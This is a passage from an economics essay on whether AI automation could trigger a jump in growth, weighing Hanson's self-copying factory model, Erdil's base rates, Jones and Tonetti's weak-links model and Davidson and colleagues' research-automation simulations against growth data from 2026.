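2. People consume most of what an economy produces. If they save 20 percent, sA is about 1.67.
3. Subtracting 0.05 leaves a growth rate of 1.62 a year.
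4. The economy's doubling time is 0.69 / 1.62, or 0.43 years, which is about five months.

The economy therefore takes five times as long to double as the factory does. To double every month at the same saving rate, it would need machines that copy themselves in six days. People might save more when capital earns such high returns, but Trammell and Korinek note that the saving rate could also fall.

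The result depends mostly on A, and Hanson's post gives no data for "weeks to months". Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, start their model of the US economy with capital worth 2.5 years of output, so A is 0.4. With machines that expensive and the same saving and wear, replacing every worker would give growth of 3 percent a year and a doubling time of 23 years, about the same as now. Hanson's argument needs an A about 20 times as high across the whole economy, not just in its factories. A factory that can build its own machine tools in a month still needs steel, chips and electricity, and mines and power stations may take years to build.

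Limited natural resources might not slow growth for some time. Trammell and Korinek consider a model in which land, which represents everything in fixed supply, earns 5 percent of income. If machines didn't wear out and technology didn't improve, the stock of machines would have to double about twenty times, growing about a millionfold, before its growth rate halved. Hanson expects the whole next growth mode to last only about ten doublings. In the long run, growth in the model settles at about 13 times its rate before automation. Growth of 2 percent a year would therefore rise to 27 percent, and the economy would double in under three years.

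A stricter limit could matter much sooner. Trammell and Korinek think such a limit is unlikely to constrain growth in the foreseeable future, partly because people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. But if energy use grew in line with output, an economy that doubled every month would use up that margin in just over a year.

The AK model gives a steady doubling time only if A stays constant. If technology keeps improving the machines, the growth rate keeps rising. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next. Such continuous acceleration would not be a new growth mode of the kind in Hanson's series.

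### How a cause and a base rate combine

A plausible cause should raise the probability of a jump, but by how much? Ege Erdil worked this out in 2022. His model, which counts doublings of world product, gives a 14 percent chance of a jump within two doublings, or about 40 years. That is odds of 14 to 86, or roughly 1 to 6. Bayes' rule then gives

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

To reach even odds, the evidence has to be about six times as likely if a jump is near as if it isn't, which is a likelihood ratio of six. Erdil thought that the AI progress of 2022 fell far short of that, though he considered AI the most likely cause of a jump. If a jump came within about a century, he gave AI a 65 percent chance of being the cause and assigned most of the rest to technologies that nobody can yet foresee. He noted that industry wasn't growing particularly fast in 1400 either, centuries before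 the Industrial Revolution.

The table applies the same rule to other starting probabilities from the doubling counts. The second row multiplies Erdil's 14 percent by the 54 percent chance that a jump is coming at all.

| Starting point | Chance within two doublings | With a likelihood ratio of 6 | With a likelihood ratio of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto distribution | 5% | 24% | 72% |
| Erdil's model, allowing for no jump | 7% | 32% | 80% |
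| Erdil's model | 14% | 49% | 89% |
| Normal distribution | 48% | 85% | 98% |

The starting probability still matters, especially for someone who accepts the normal distribution and hardly needs a cause to forecast another jump. But a forecaster who starts at Erdil's 14 percent and ends above one half is relying mostly on evidence about AI. Estimating the likelihood ratio from history would require knowing how often the world looks as it does now shortly before a jump, and how often it looks this way when no jump follows. Only two jumps are on record, and there was no AI before either, so the ratio has to come from economic theory and judgement.

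Hanson gives a reason to doubt that most proposed causes would produce another growth transition. Thousands of factors affect growth, so there are millions of possible feedback loops between them. For example, denser cities produce more innovation, which makes it possible to build taller, denser cities. Yet by his count only about five transitions have ever happened, so loops strong enough to cause one must be extremely rare. He therefore asks for strong additional arguments before anyone singles out an intelligence explosion, in which machines repeatedly make themselves more intelligent.

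Hanson makes an exception for labour from factories, because standard growth theory already implies a large effect. He also argues that if an intelligence explosion requires machines at least as smart as humans, those machines would transform the factories first. That order isn't certain, because software can improve without new factories, and a machine that can do research may still be unable to repair a pump.

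### Weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, expects AI to be transformative but doubts that growth will speed up quickly. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), he notes that US growth has been stable at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the published version, which lists electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet among the inventions of that period. None of them seems to have changed the long-run growth rate. Computing power on an ordinary desk has risen about 100 million-fold since the early 1970s without a matching rise in the productivity of the people using it.

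This record shows that a technology can spread through the whole economy without causing a jump, so an impressive new technology is weak evidence that a jump is near. It doesn't show that jumps have stopped, since Hanson's model also predicts steady growth within a mode. In the slides for a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), Jones suggests that the great inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI might only keep it at 2 percent for a while longer.

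Jones attributes the steady growth to weak links. Most products require many tasks, and doing one extremely well does little to make up for doing another badly. The space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle, and better engines would not have saved it.

Jones and Tonetti put this into a formula. Suppose machines could do an unlimited amount of some kind of work that now accounts for a share c of GDP. Output would then be multiplied by

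(1 / (1 − c))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At 1 or above, unlimited work of one kind would make output infinite. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. The table gives the multiple of current output for three values of σ. Its last row treats the tasks as equally important.

| Work that machines do without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
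|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work, a third of GDP | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of all tasks | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Hanson's argument requires machines to replace "almost all" workers, and the last row shows how much the result depends on the tasks people still do. If people still had to do 5 percent of the tasks and σ were 0.3, output would rise less than fourfold, or under two doublings. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year. If σ were 0.75, the same automation would allow output to double 13 times, more than Hanson expects from the entire mode.

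Jones and Tonetti also simulate automation over time, letting it speed up the discovery of new ideas. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be at constant growth. If machines across the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

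Jones therefore doesn't reject Hanson's mechanism. When machines can do every task, Jones and Tonetti's model becomes an AK model in which A also grows, and growth explodes. Under the historical pattern, though, no one could tell from output alone for 75 years whether the economy was on the path with full or incomplete automation.

These dates are uncertain too. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half the tool's estimate, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They also describe the numbers in their March draft as preliminary. The highest growth rate labelled in the fast scenario was 9.6 percent in that draft and 13.0 percent in Jones's May slides.

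### Automating research

An economy might remove its weak links much faster if AI automated the research needed to remove them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops. In the first, several research sectors improve one another. Better software can help design chips, for example, and better chips can run more software research. In the second, higher economic output pays for more research. Diminishing returns counteract both loops, because new ideas get harder to find. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns.

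Numbers from Jones and Tonetti's model illustrate this condition. They assume that ideas get harder to find so quickly that, with constant research effort, each doubling of the stock of ideas cuts its growth rate to an eighth. Research effort must therefore rise more than eightfold with each doubling for growth to accelerate. That is very difficult as long as people have to do some of the essential work. But in the business calibration, each doubling of ideas makes machines about 17 times as productive. If machines did everything, output would rise at least 17-fold, and research spending, which is a fixed share of output, would rise with it, enough for growth to accelerate.

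In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues found that fully automating software research, together with 5 percent automation in other sectors, produces a singularity, in which the model's output becomes infinite within six years. The result holds despite bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, and this is the main point on which Jones is more cautious. The simulation assumes the full automation of software research, so it doesn't predict when AI will achieve it.

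In the 2026 model, "explosive" growth means that the growth rate itself keeps rising, whereas Davidson used the word in 2021 for growth of world product above 30 percent a year. An economy whose growth rate rose from 2 to 2.5 percent over fifty years, and kept rising, could be explosive in the first sense while still growing far more slowly than 30 percent a year. Neither definition requires the economy to double in weeks.

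### Capability and output in late 2026

AI capability has advanced quickly without a similar rise in economic growth. Davidson and colleagues write that AI companies increasingly use AI to speed up their own research. Jones reports in slides from May that Claude Opus 4.5 did better than any human on Anthropic's two-hour coding exam. Anthropic now has a stronger model. Yet the IMF's October forecast for world growth in 2026 is only 3.1 percent.

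Ordinary growth doesn't rule out a sudden jump. But Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario starts with income per person growing by 4.2 percent a year, so ordinary growth is evidence that the scenario doesn't describe the present.

The evidence from AI capability is harder to weigh because its strength depends on which economic model is right. If automated research can remove the remaining bottlenecks, rapid progress in coding and research is much more likely to signal an approaching jump, and a likelihood ratio above six seems reasonable. But if weak links are as hard to remove as Jones thinks, similar progress could continue for decades with little effect on growth, and the ratio should be closer to one.

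### Who still needs the three doubling times?

Neither side of this dispute relies on the record of past jumps in growth. Jones and Tonetti use American data since 1950, and Davidson and colleagues calibrate their simulation to AI progress. Neither result would change if economists revised their estimate of the foraging economy's doubling time from 200,000 years to 22,000. Trammell and Korinek do appeal to history, but only to argue that growth could speed up again as it did with the industrial revolution, and that argument needs just one past acceleration.

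Hanson's factory model doesn't depend on the series either, since its doubling time comes from s, A and d. He presents the model and the series as supporting each other, because human-level AI might arrive at about the time the series suggests and cause a jump of about the right size. The match in size is weak support. The worked example gives a doubling time of five months, fairly close to the one to four months that come from repeating a past jump, but values of A from 0.4 to 42 would give doubling times from 23 years to one month. Without measurements of how fast a whole automated economy could copy itself, it is too easy to choose a value of A that agrees with the series.

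Knowing the cause also makes the old jump factors less relevant. Neither farming nor industry began with machines that could replace all human labour, so there is little reason to expect this change to be the same size as the earlier ones. If economists could measure A, they would learn much more about the next doubling time than from a better estimate of how fast foragers multiplied.

The historical record is still useful for setting a starting probability before considering AI. But Erdil's 14 percent depends on how many times the economy doubled in each mode, not on how long each doubling took. The only doubling time he needs is the current one, to convert doublings into years.
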